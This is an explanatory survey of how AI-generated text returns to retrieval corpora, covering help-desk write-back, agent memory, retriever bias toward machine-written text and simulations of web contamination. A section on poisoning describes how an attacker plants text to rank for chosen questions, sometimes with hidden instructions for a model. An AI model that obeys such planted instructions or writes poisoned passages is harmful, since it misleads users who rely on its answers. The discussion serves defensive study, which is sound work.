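# Generated Text in Retrieval Corpora: How It Returns, What It Degrades and How It Is Exploited

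## How does generated text get back into a retrieval corpus?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up passages in a stored collection of text and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. The collection, or retrieval corpus, can be an index of the public web, a company's help articles, or the notes an AI agent keeps between sessions. The main attraction of RAG is that it makes knowledge easy to change. A language model's own knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, and changing it requires more training. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that the operator of a RAG system can refresh the index instead.

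Language models now write web articles, help-desk documentation and their own working notes, and some of this text ends up in the collections that later questions search. A model's output then comes back as evidence, sometimes to the model that wrote it. Usually nobody intends this, although an adversary can also cause it deliberately. Many systems therefore no longer fit the conventional design, which *Bidirectional RAG* (2025) describes as one where operators fill the corpus once and the model only reads from it.

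### From a question to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into chunks, passages short enough for a model to take in several at once, and adds them to an index. When a question arrives, the retriever scores the chunks against it and keeps the k best, where k is often about ten. The model receives the question and those k chunks and writes an answer, usually with citations. *Test-time Corpus Feedback* (2025) expresses this as a = G(q, d₁, …, d_k), where the generator G produces the answer a from the question q and the retrieved documents d₁ to d_k. The formula has no term for who wrote a document or where its author got the facts. A system can store that information with the text, but the basic method works without it.

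Retrievers score text in two main ways. The older one matches words, and its standard formula is BM25, which adds up a score for each question word found in a chunk. Rare words count for more than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. Long chunks are scored lower because they contain more words of every kind. BM25 is fast and needs no neural network, but a search for "car" will not find a passage that only mentions automobiles.

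Dense retrieval deals with that problem by comparing meanings. A neural network turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that works like a position on a map, and is trained to place texts of similar meaning close together. It also embeds the question, and the retriever picks the nearest chunks, typically by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The baseline in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) retrieves this way from 120 health documents. Ten of them contain false or misleading medical claims, which the experimenters wrote to sit close to the test questions. Cosine similarity does not penalise them because it measures whether a passage is about the question, not whether it is right.

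Many systems then add a reranker, a slower model that analyzes the shortlist in more detail and reorders it. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, compared a small language model used this way with BM25 on 1,000 questions, with ten Google results for each. The language model scored 0.6251 and BM25 scored 0.6125 on nDCG@5, which measures how well a ranker places good documents in the top five and has a maximum of 1. The gap is small for a method that needs much more computation, but Google had already chosen the documents, so a ranker had fewer chances to make mistakes.

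### The public web

Someone asks a chatbot a question, has it expand the answer into an article, and posts the article online. A search engine's crawler then adds the page to the index. When someone later asks a similar question, the chatbot's search tool may return that page, and the model treats it as an outside source. Druck and Smith (2026) based their simulations in *RAG Collapse* on this sequence. They call a page self-authored when the model that retrieves it also generated it from its own earlier answer. Both work at Graphite Growth, which had earlier estimated that about as many new web articles were coming from AI as from people.

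Anyone who can publish a page can add to this corpus, and every system that searches the index reads from it, so text from one company's model easily reaches another's. A page stays in the corpus as long as its owner keeps it online and the index keeps listing it.

Removing a page from search results is difficult for anyone but the site's owner. A successful request through Google's *Removals and SafeSearch reports tool* hides a page for only about six months, and Google can keep crawling it in the meantime. According to Google, the owner can remove a page permanently by deleting or changing the content and having the server report the page as missing, by putting it behind a password, or by adding a "noindex" tag, which tells search engines to leave it out. Google says that people who don't own a page can't remove it from the results unless it contains personal information about them, so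 a person harmed by a false page often can't get it removed. These rules cover only Google's search engine, and copies on other sites or in other companies' indexes need separate requests.

### The company knowledge base

Write-back means storing a system's own output in a corpus from which it later retrieves. *Bidirectional RAG* warns that a system that stored every answer would quickly fill its corpus with its own inventions, and researchers have built various checks to prevent that. Write-back can also happen by hand, without an experimental architecture, as when an employee saves an AI-drafted memo to a shared drive that the company's assistant searches.

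Some commercial help-desk software has a built-in feature that adds generated text to its knowledge base. Microsoft sells a Customer Knowledge Management Agent that starts work when a service representative resolves a case or closes a conversation. The agent compares the content with the existing knowledge base and, if it determines that a new article is needed, writes one from the case notes, emails and conversation summary. An administrator can let it publish articles immediately to an internal audience of service representatives and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Copilot draws on the same knowledge base for its replies, so one product both generates the articles and retrieves them. The agent can also process up to 100,000 old cases or conversations in one run, and nobody can stop a run once it has started.

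How much human review generated articles get before publication depends on the settings. In Microsoft's system, administrators can hold new articles as "pending" until a reviewer approves them, or publish articles that count as compliant without review. Microsoft's *Update knowledge base using customer knowledge management agent* advertises that organisations can respond to new issues "in minutes", but a mistaken article would be published just as quickly. According to ServiceNow's *Generate a knowledge article from the Service Operations Workspace for ITSM*, the feature that drafts articles from resolved incidents is on by default. Salesforce saves its AI's articles as drafts and tells staff to review them.

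Employees and the agent formally write to such a store, but customers also contribute to it, because the articles are based on their emails and chats. Staff and the company's assistant read it, and so does the public if the company exports articles to its website. An article stays until someone changes or withdraws it, unless it has an expiry date. Microsoft's *Describe knowledge management in Dynamics 365 Customer Service* mentions expiry dates as an option.

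Once somebody notices which article is wrong, deleting it is much easier here than on the web because one organisation controls the store. *Training the Knowledge Base through Evidence Distillation and Write-Back Enrichment* (2026) makes deletion easier still by keeping generated records in a separate index, which the operator can roll back without changing the original documents.

### The agent's memory

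According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), early RAG systems kept nothing from one question to the next, while a newer family stores past dialogue, search history and the model's own generated thoughts. AI agents, which work through long, multi-step tasks, depend heavily on such records. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) reduce memory handling to four actions (add, update, delete and retrieve) that the agent chooses between as it works.

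For example, Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of files that its model, Claude, can create, read, edit and delete. An automatic instruction tells Claude to look through this directory before doing anything else, so it starts each session with what it wrote in earlier ones. *How Claude remembers your project* describes a related feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in which Claude writes its own notes from the user's corrections and preferences.

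The agent writes the memories, but what it writes depends on what users tell it and on any web pages, files and emails it has read. Usually the memories reach few readers, often only one user's later sessions, but they reach more when developers let several sessions share a store. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, sessions can both read and write to such a store by default, but a developer can make access read-only, in which case the file system rejects writes.

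How long a note lasts depends on the product. Anthropic's memory tool leaves storage to the developer, and Anthropic suggests periodically deleting files that nobody has opened for a long time. OpenAI says ChatGPT keeps saved memories until the user deletes them. ChatGPT also stores them apart from the conversations they came from, so deleting a conversation that contained a mistake may leave the mistake in memory. In *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI tells users to delete both the conversation and the saved memory, and to check their files and connected apps for the same information.

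### How one error becomes two witnesses

A hypothetical maker of espresso machines sells two models, the K4 and the K6. A table in its manual lists the water filter's life as 200 litres for the K4 and 400 litres for the K6. The indexing software splits the table so that the 400 figure ends up in a chunk without its heading. When a customer asks the company's assistant how long the K4's filter lasts, the retriever returns that chunk and the assistant incorrectly answers 400 litres. The customer says thank you, and a representative closes the case.

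The knowledge agent now finds no article about K4 filters, so it writes one titled "How often should I change the K4 water filter?" and publishes it internally and on the public help site. A month later, a trainer asks the assistant the same question. The article ranks above the manual's table because its title nearly matches the trainer's wording, and the trainer copies the 400-litre figure into a handbook for new staff. Around the same time, a coffee blogger has a chatbot write a maintenance guide, and the chatbot's web search finds the help article.

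Then a technician who half remembers the figure as 200 asks the assistant to check. The assistant searches the company's documents and the web, and retrieves the handbook and the blog post. They have different authors, wording and sites, but both give 400 litres, so the assistant reports that two sources confirm that figure.

The technician was right to look for a second source, but both documents derive from the help article, which derives from one misread table. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses grading rules that group an agent's cited sources by "evidence root", the act of measuring, interviewing or experimenting that produced the information. A claim counts as corroborated only if its sources have at least two distinct roots. A paraphrase with no fact-gathering of its own does not add a root, so the handbook and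 the blog post count as one source.

*Grading the Narrators* (2026) goes further, with a scheme named after the way Islamic scholars grade the chain of people who passed on a saying of the Prophet. The scheme does not count two texts as corroborating each other if they share an upstream source or come from the same family of models. The second condition seems right because two copies of a model can misread the same table in the same way, even if neither copied the other. In tests of eight situations where corroboration should fail, the system correctly withheld it every time. But such a rule needs a record of where each text came from, and the blogger in the example left none.

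Nobody has a record of which documents on the live web are copies and which are real corroboration, so researchers who want to study the difference have to build a corpus in which they already know. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) uses a corpus of 1,500 documents, with fifteen written separately for each of 100 fictional events, in genres from news to blogs. The events are fictional so that no model could have learned about them in training.

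### How this differs from model collapse

An older worry about generated text concerns training. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when developers train language models on the output of earlier models, generation after generation, the outputs lose diversity and eventually stop resembling the original human text. This effect is known as model collapse. Druck and Smith explain the cause with a fair die that is rolled ten times and then reweighted to match the results. If no 2 comes up, a 2 becomes impossible in every later round. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one face about 73% of the time.

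Retrieval can lose rare answers in a similar way, since each generated article is a small sample of what the model might have written. Yu and colleagues nevertheless treat retrieval failure as a separate phenomenon, and the mechanism supports this distinction because the model's weights don't change. Model collapse occurs only after a developer gathers new data and trains a new model, whereas a record in a retrieval corpus can affect the answer to the next question that matches it.

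A single record also carries far more weight in retrieval than in training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* that training averages over a whole corpus, while an agent reads only a few records at a time. One false page among billions will hardly affect a training run, but as one of ten retrieved passages it makes up a tenth of the evidence. In Druck and Smith's simulations, answers could begin to narrow after the model had retrieved just one page that it had generated.

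Retrieval errors are at least reversible in principle. Once a record is deleted, the next answer no longer draws on it, whereas a developer cannot simply remove one document's influence from a model's weights. In practice, someone also has to find every text derived from that record. If the espresso company deletes its help article, the handbook and the blog post still contain the 400-litre figure, and the assistant can pick up the error again from either. Some stores never delete records. Chen and colleagues study an agent with such a store, where correct records can dilute a false one but never remove it.

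### The same path with an attacker

Nobody in the espresso story meant any harm, but a rival who wanted the company's customers to ruin their machines could have used all the same routes, by posting a maintenance guide, emailing the help desk a wrong figure, or leaving a document where an agent would read it and take notes. In a poisoning attack, an adversary places text in a corpus, or causes a system to place it there, to change later outputs. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the attacker does not need to tamper with the model or the user's question. Of the 64 attack papers it covers, 42 describe attacks that start by getting malicious content into the store before retrieval.

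An attacker writes a passage to rank well for a chosen question and push the answer in a chosen direction, whereas an accidental error does damage only if it happens to rank well for a question people ask. The attacker may also hide instructions in the passage for the model to follow. Once the passage is stored, though, it can look much like an honest mistake. Lam and colleagues list both an agent's own hallucinations and an outsider's malicious insertions among the things an agent may take into memory as valid knowledge.

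## Do search and ranking systems favour machine-written text?

A generated page can affect an answer only if the retriever puts it among the few passages that the model reads. In 2024, Sunhao Dai and colleagues reported in *Neural Retrievers Are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* that dense retrievers tended to rank a language model's rewrite of a passage above the human original, although the two meant the same thing. They called this source bias. It is separate from any preference a model has for citing its own text, which applies only after retrieval.

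Later researchers have reproduced the finding but disagree about its cause. If every retriever built on a neural language model has the bias, operators can only correct for it afterwards, but if the bias comes from the training data, a developer could train a retriever without it.

### Comparing a passage with its rewrite

Ordinary AI-written and human-written pages differ in subject, accuracy and length, so comparing their ranks would reveal little about the effect of authorship. Dai's team therefore had Llama 2, a language model from Meta, rewrite each passage in existing human-written collections without changing its meaning. They put both versions in one index and searched it using each collection's test questions. Both versions answer a question equally well, so an unbiased retriever should rank each ahead about half the time.

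The usual score builds on nDCG, which gives a relevant passage less credit the further down it appears. At rank i it earns 1/log₂(1 + i), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. Researchers calculate nDCG twice from the same ranking, once counting only human passages as relevant (H) and once counting only machine passages (L), and combine the results:

Relative Δ = 100 × (H − L) / ½(H + L)

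Negative values mean that the retriever favours machine text, and the scale runs from −200 to 200. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) prints the formula without the ½, but the values in its tables are calculated with it.

Suppose a retriever returns these five passages for a question with one correct human passage and its rewrite:

| Rank | Passage | Relevant? | Weight |
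|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine rewrite of the correct passage | Yes | 1.00 |
| 2 | Human original of the correct passage | Yes | 0.63 |
| 3 | Another human passage | No | 0.50 |
| 4 | Another machine passage | No | 0.43 |
| 5 | Another human passage | No | 0.39 |

Here H is 0.63 and L is 1, so Relative Δ is about −45, a clear preference for machine text.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, object that this score depends on relevance labels, which are often incomplete. In their example, human passages take six of the top ten places, including the first two, but machine text still scores higher, 0.93 to 0.68, because nobody had labelled the top two passages. Their alternative, ΔNDSR, does not use relevance. It subtracts the machine passages' share of the total weight from the human passages' share, giving a value between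 −1 and 1.

That measure can be swayed by irrelevant passages. In the five-passage ranking above, human passages hold 1.52 of the 2.95 points of weight, so ΔNDSR is +0.03, a very slight preference for human text. The retriever put the rewrite above the original, but two irrelevant passages outweighed this. The two scores can therefore disagree about the direction of a bias, which matters when comparing papers that use different scores.

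Xion and Nejdl repeated the original test on SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific passages, and on NQ320K, which has 109,739 passages for general questions. ANCE, a widely used dense retriever, put the correct human passage first for 15.3% of the SciFact questions and its machine rewrite first for 24.7%, a Relative Δ of −47.0. Two other retrievers, TAS-B and a version of Contriever, also favoured the rewrites on both collections. ANCE's Relative Δ shrank to −14.2 when the score covered the top five places, probably because both versions often appear there.

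### Are retrievers rewarding predictable text?

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text word by word and assigns a probability to each next word, and the perplexity of n words is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Generated text usually has low perplexity because a language model writes by picking words that it rates as probable. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that generated rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals in all 12 collections it tested. The average fell from 31.09 to 17.79 for posts about finance, but only from 7.75 to 6.72 for SciFact.

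Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perplexity-Trap* that retrievers score text higher because of this predictability. They had Llama 2 rewrite the same passages at different temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable rewrites, which the retriever ANCE scored as more relevant. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets. Human annotators found only small differences in quality between the rewrites, but temperature can also change the wording in ways that perplexity doesn't capture.

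Small differences in meaning could still distort the comparison, so Wang and colleagues also ran a two-stage regression, which economists use to separate a cause from factors that vary with it. The first stage predicts a passage's perplexity only from whether a person or a machine wrote it. The second estimates how the retriever's score changes with that predicted perplexity. They tested six retrievers on three datasets, and ten of the 18 estimates were negative and statistically significant. None was significantly positive, but on SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, only one of the six estimates was significant.

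The regression assumes that authorship affects the score only through perplexity. With only two kinds of author, the estimate is the average gap in score between machine and human passages divided by the average gap in perplexity. Machine text has lower perplexity, so the estimate is negative whenever a retriever favours machine text, even if it does so because of word choice or length. The regression is therefore good evidence that the bias exists but much weaker evidence about its cause.

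Their third argument is mathematical. Most dense retrievers start as a model such as BERT, which learned language by predicting hidden words, and only later learn to match questions with passages. Write L₁ for the error in word prediction, L₂ for the error in retrieval and e for a passage's embedding. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

∂L₂/∂e = K ⊙ ∂L₁/∂e

where every entry of K is positive and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A small change to the embedding that makes the passage's words easier to predict therefore also raises its relevance score. The conditions are demanding. For example, the averaged embeddings of a question and a relevant passage must point in exactly the same direction, and retrieval training must leave the link between embeddings and words intact. If the result holds in practice, better language modelling makes a retriever both more accurate and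 more biased. Wang and colleagues accordingly call the bias inherent to retrievers of this kind.

### Or did relevance labels teach them?

Xion and Nejdl noticed that the retrievers in the original finding had also all been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. To separate the effect of this training from that of the models themselves, they took four retrievers that had not yet been trained on such labels and trained each on different collections. The table gives Relative Δ for first place at each stage.

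| Retriever and test collection | Before training on labels | After MS MARCO | After human text from the test collection | After machine rewrites of that text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
| Contriever, NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| E5, SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| E5, NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
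| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever All, SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
| AugTriever All, NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

Before training on labelled data, the retrievers had strong preferences, some for human text and others for machine text. After training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight results favoured machine text. Xion and Nejdl call this a consistent shift towards machine text. That overstates it, because in three of the eight results the retriever had favoured machine text much more strongly before this training. Some of the trained retrievers were also poor at finding the right passage. After MS MARCO, AugTriever TQGen+ ranked the right human passage first for only 3.0% of SciFact's 300 questions, down from 21.7%. Its score of −75.9 therefore compares about nine questions where the human passage ranked first with about twenty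 where the machine passage did.

The last two columns are more convincing because they compare the same retriever trained with the same settings on two versions of the same passages. In all eight rows, training on the machine-written version shifted its preference towards machine-written text. As more generated text enters training sets, future retrievers could become more biased without anyone intending it.

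Huang, Bi and colleagues ran a larger comparison of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on every dataset, although the preference was not always significant. The five general-purpose embedding models, which are trained on broader mixtures of data, had no common preference. For example, BCE favoured human text on 12 datasets, while GTE favoured machine text on 13.

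They then took three retrievers that had not been trained on relevance labels and trained them on MS MARCO. Of the 42 combinations of retriever and dataset, 16 favoured machine text before this training and 38 did afterwards. Eight combinations shifted towards human text, and all eight had favoured machine text beforehand. Training on MS MARCO seems to move retrievers towards a moderate preference for machine text, whether their initial preference was weaker or stronger. This also fits the odd rows in Xion and Nejdl's results.

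Labels could have this effect because of how a retriever learns from them. In contrastive training, it sees a question with one passage marked relevant (the positive) and several others (the negatives), and it adjusts its embeddings to score the positive higher. Huang, Bi and colleagues show that the ideal score is

s(q, d) = log [p₊(d | q) / p₋(d | q)] + C(q)

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of drawing passage d as a positive or a negative for question q, and C is the same for every passage. Suppose that, among passages with the same meaning, polished prose is twice as common in the positives as in the negatives. The ideal score then gives polished prose a bonus of log 2 for its style alone.

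In MS MARCO, the positives differ in style from the negatives. They have lower perplexity, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and use very slightly rarer words. The negatives were all the passages that nobody had marked as relevant, so some may be relevant. Llama 2's rewrites differ from human passages in the same two ways. Huang, Bi and colleagues also compared embeddings and found that the average step from a human passage to its rewrite points in roughly the same direction as the average step from a negative to a positive. A retriever that has learned to prefer positives would therefore tend to prefer rewrites too.

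Length explains part of the preference for machine text, since the rewrites were mostly shorter than the originals and some retrievers favour short passages. When Huang, Bi and colleagues had another model write versions that were 3% to 45% longer than the originals, the five label-trained retrievers still favoured machine text in 64 of 70 combinations, but often less strongly.

### Keyword rankers follow the question's wording

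Dai's team found that BM25, the standard keyword formula, tended to rank human text above machine-written text. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested BM25 and three other keyword rankers on eight datasets, with passages rewritten by Llama 3. They also had GPT-4 rewrite the questions, because AI systems increasingly write their own search queries.

When people wrote the questions, all 32 combinations of ranker and dataset favoured human-written passages over machine-written ones. When GPT-4 wrote them, this preference weakened in every combination and reversed in half. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive values favour human-written passages, BM25's preference fell from +0.366 to +0.014 on ANTIQUE, a collection of questions and answers from online forums. On MS MARCO it fell from +0.346 to +0.194, so BM25 still favoured human-written passages there.

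A keyword ranker rewards shared words, and models choose words differently from people. Llama 3 often replaced "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically", so a person who searches for "important" is more likely to match the original. Huang, Chen and colleagues formalise this with KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For one of the rankers, query likelihood, they prove that the expected score cannot exceed

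−KL(P_Q ‖ P_D) + constant

where P_Q and P_D are the word distributions of the questions and the documents. An upper limit doesn't prove that the closer collection will rank higher, but the measurements support the idea. The difference in KL divergence between human and machine passages correlated with the rankers' preferences at 0.93 to 0.96.

Unlike the tests of dense retrievers, this one also included text a model had written from scratch. On a collection of questions answered by both people and ChatGPT, BM25 ranked the human answers somewhat higher, with an average preference of +0.15. Keyword search may therefore offset some of a dense retriever's bias when people type the questions, but it would help less when an agent writes its own queries.

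### What it costs to remove the bias

Wang and colleagues propose correcting the scores of an existing retriever. Their method, Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC), uses the perplexity effect β from their regression, estimated on just 128 training examples, and calculates

corrected score = original score − β × perplexity

Because β is usually negative, this gives less predictable passages a bonus. Ranking quality (nDCG for the top three places, on a 100-point scale) usually changed by less than two points and sometimes improved. The exception was the BERT retriever, whose score on medical questions about COVID-19 fell from 53.72 to 45.88.

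The correction often fails to make retrievers neutral. On SCIDOCS it left all six favouring human text, and four ended up further from neutral than before. ANCE, for example, went from −1.57 to +26.26. On the COVID-19 questions, TAS-B went from −73.36 to −37.42, so about half of its bias remained. A bonus for surprising text would also raise the ranking of garbled pages, which seems undesirable in a search engine.

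Huang, Bi and colleagues instead remove part of each passage's embedding. They average the difference between the embeddings of human passages and their rewrites over 1,100 pairs, then subtract each embedding's component in that direction. Averaged over the 14 datasets, this left 13% of ANCE's bias but 68% of the bias of DRAGON, another label-trained retriever. In a direct comparison on five datasets, it left 51.2% of the original bias, while CDC left 64.5%. The comparison did not measure how much either method harms ranking quality.

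They also tried to prevent the bias during training by changing which passages serve as negatives. Developers often use hard negatives, passages that look relevant but carry no label. If the retriever trains only against passages that annotators marked relevant to other questions, polished style no longer separates positives from negatives. Average ΔNDSR improved from −0.097 to −0.023, while nDCG@5 fell from 0.493 to 0.475. The result fits the label-based explanation, but these negatives are also easier to tell apart from the right answer, which may also have affected the bias.

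### Inherent or learned?

The evidence favours training as the cause of the bias towards machine-written text. SimCSE, a retriever built on BERT, favoured human text on 13 of the 14 datasets before Huang, Bi and colleagues trained it on MS MARCO, and on none afterwards. Wang and colleagues' theory allows a weak retriever such as SimCSE to have less bias, but it doesn't explain why one would strongly prefer human text.

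Their predicted trade-off between accuracy and bias doesn't always hold either. On Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, the finished version of E5 and DRAGON had the same ranking quality, with an nDCG of 0.790 for the top five results, but E5 favoured human text (+0.153) and DRAGON favoured machine text (−0.099).

E5 also fits the label explanation poorly, because its developers included MS MARCO in its training. Xion and Nejdl found that the finished E5 favoured machine text on both of their collections, but Huang, Bi and colleagues found almost no preference on SciFact. The two teams used different scores, Relative Δ and ΔNDSR, which may be enough to explain the disagreement. Huang, Bi and colleagues call relevance labels a plausible contributor to the bias, not its sole cause.

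Perplexity probably plays a smaller part than Wang and colleagues claim. Xion and Nejdl attached BERT's word-prediction layer to E5 and Contriever to measure how predictable each passage was to the retriever. If perplexity drove the ranking, the more predictable version of a passage should usually have scored higher. It did so about half the time, and only 42.2% of the time for Contriever on SciFact. This test isn't decisive, because BERT's layer may no longer fit an encoder that has since had other training, and Contriever was also among the retrievers for which Wang and colleagues had found the least effect. But Huang, Bi and colleagues tested five other retrievers on 57.6 million question-passage pairs and found only very weak correlations between perplexity and score, from −0.021 to −0.033. Most of those passages were not rewrites of one another, so differences in subject could hide a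 stronger effect.

Perplexity may still be one of several stylistic cues that retrievers learn from labelled data. All four of Xion and Nejdl's retrievers favoured human text after training on NQ320K but usually favoured machine text after training on MS MARCO, although people wrote the passages in both datasets. Nobody has yet explained this difference, so for now a developer can't predict a retriever's preference from the fact that it trained on human writing, and would have to run the paired test on it.

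## What happens to answers as generated pages accumulate on the web?

As generated pages accumulate, answers can lose accuracy if false claims displace true ones, and they can lose diversity if a question that used to get many different answers starts getting the same one every time. Either can happen without the other. If every chatbot recommends the same restaurant, the answers are less diverse, but the restaurant may still be excellent. Variety isn't useful for some questions, such as who won the 2024 Super Bowl, where, as Axios noted in *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*, everyone who asks wants the same correct answer.

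In simulations so far, answers mostly stayed about as accurate as before, but their sources, and often the answers themselves, became much more alike.

### How many of the pages that chatbots cite are generated?

Druck and Smith collected the pages that ChatGPT cited when answering about 1,000 questions and ran them through GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector. It classified 38.9% of the pages as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Most of the questions ask for recommendations, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and marketers write many pages to answer such questions. For more general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, the share was lower, at 20.6% in January and 27.5% in June.

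An independent audit, *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), found far fewer. The researchers asked four chatbots 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and the chatbots cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could collect the text of 19,154 of them, and another detector, Pangram, classified about 16% of these as generated. The share was 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7% for Google's Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

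The audit's figure for ChatGPT, 7.3%, is less than a fifth of Druck and Smith's. Part of the gap comes from how the pages were counted. The audit divided 765 generated pages by all 10,453 that ChatGPT cited, including those whose text the researchers couldn't collect and so couldn't check. Druck and Smith also counted pages that GPTZero labelled "Mixed", which may include human articles with some AI editing. But the choice of topics probably matters most. Government sites and academic publishers were among the most cited sources in the audit, and few of them have a reason to mass-produce articles recommending products such as headphones.

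Both estimates also depend on how well the detectors work. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 generated ones, and neither detector made a mistake. They also tested 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. Each detector missed about 30% of these, and the two disagreed on 19 articles. Nobody confirmed that all 105 articles were generated, so the true miss rate may be lower. Still, both surveys probably undercount pages that a model wrote from start to finish. The tests provide little evidence about pages that a person wrote and a model polished, which detectors may classify as either human or generated.

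In the audit, Pangram flagged pages as generated on 1,754 sites, and on two-thirds of those sites it flagged only one page. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages and found no statement that AI had been used.

A detector can't show whether a generated page is true or whether the chatbot citing it also wrote it. Researchers have studied how such pages affect answers by building small artificial webs and adding generated text to them round by round.

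### Search results get worse while answers stay the same

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) is an early simulation of this accumulation, using models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. It started with a collection of human-written text and 800 questions, 200 from each of four standard test sets. First, five language models answered every question without retrieval, and the researchers added the answers to the collection. From then on, a retriever found five passages for each question, and the models used them to write new answers, which were also added. A script removed phrases such as "As an AI language model" that would have identified the text as generated. After ten rounds, the models had contributed 50 texts for each question.

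Chen and colleagues measured retrieval by the share of questions for which at least one of the top five passages contained the correct answer. They counted a model's own answer as correct if it contained the expected words.

At first, the generated text often helped retrieval. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, BM25 found a correct passage for 62.5% of questions before the corpus included generated text and for 82.0% afterwards. Stronger retrievers had less to gain, and some did slightly worse. The dense retriever BGE fell from 77.0% to 73.0% on Natural Questions (NQ).

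Retrieval got worse over the following rounds. Between the first round and the last, the share of questions with a correct passage in the top five fell by an average of 21.4% on NQ and 19.4% on PopQA. The models' answers, however, stayed about as accurate as before.

A simple case shows how retrieval accuracy can fall while answer accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model answers one question correctly and another incorrectly, and each question starts with one correct passage in its top five. Every round adds more of the model's answers to the corpus. The first question ends up with five correct passages, which doesn't improve its retrieval score because one was enough. The second ends up with none because wrong answers have pushed the correct passage out of the top five. Retrieval accuracy has fallen from two questions out of two to one out of two, but the model still gets one question right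 and one wrong.

Chen and colleagues found that by the tenth round, nearly all questions that the models answered correctly had correct passages in the top five, and hardly any of the others did. By then, under 1% of questions switched between right and wrong from one round to the next. So the loss of accuracy came mostly from the retrieved passages. A person who doubted a wrong answer and checked its sources would rarely have found the right answer there.

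Diversity declined as well. The top results came to share more of their wording, and after ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 on every test set. By then the models had written 50 texts for each question, enough to fill all those places. They had written each text specifically to answer that question, whereas the human passages came from a general collection. The result therefore reflects both source bias and real relevance, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

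In a further test with BM25, the researchers replaced the models with larger ones as the rounds went on, but the pattern continued. On NQ, the share of questions with a correct passage in the top 20 fell from 68.5% to 47.5%, and human text in the top five fell from 77.7% to 5.8%. The share of correct answers still rose from 29.5% to 33.7%, probably because the later models knew more.

### When the generated pages are more accurate

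Spam sites often have a model combine several existing articles into a new one that should rank well. Yu and colleagues simulated this with their 1,000 questions and the ten Google results for each. A small model, GPT-5-nano, wrote 20 new pages per question, each from a random selection of the ten originals, and the researchers added them one at a time. They tracked three rates:

- The pool contamination rate is the share of all available pages that are generated.
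- The exposure contamination rate is the generated share of the top ten results, which the answering model reads.
- The citation contamination rate is the generated share of the pages that the model cites in its answer.

All figures in the table are percentages.

| Ranker | Pool | Exposure | Citation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68.2 |
| BM25 | 33 | 42.9 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
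| BM25 | 50 | 68.1 | 76.8 | 69.1 |
| BM25 | 67 | 81.0 | 87.0 | 67.7 |
| Language model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68.4 |
| Language model | 33 | 45.1 | 52.7 | 70.2 |
| Language model | 50 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 70.9 |
| Language model | 67 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 70.2 |

When half the pool was generated, generated pages took 68% of the top ten places under BM25 and 76% under the language-model ranker. Their share of citations was higher still. BM25 usually ranked human text higher in the paired tests, but here Yu and colleagues had told the generator to act as a search-optimisation specialist and given it rare keywords from the original pages, which BM25 weights heavily.

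Answer accuracy stayed between about 68% and 71%. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy" because a company that monitored only accuracy wouldn't notice that its system now relied mostly on generated text. The warning is fair, but the generated pages in this test were also better than the originals. GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, judged 66.8% of the generated pages correct, compared with 51.7% of the original pages. Replacing weaker pages with stronger ones was unlikely to make answers much worse. Answers improved less than one might expect, perhaps because the new pages only rearranged information from the same ten originals.

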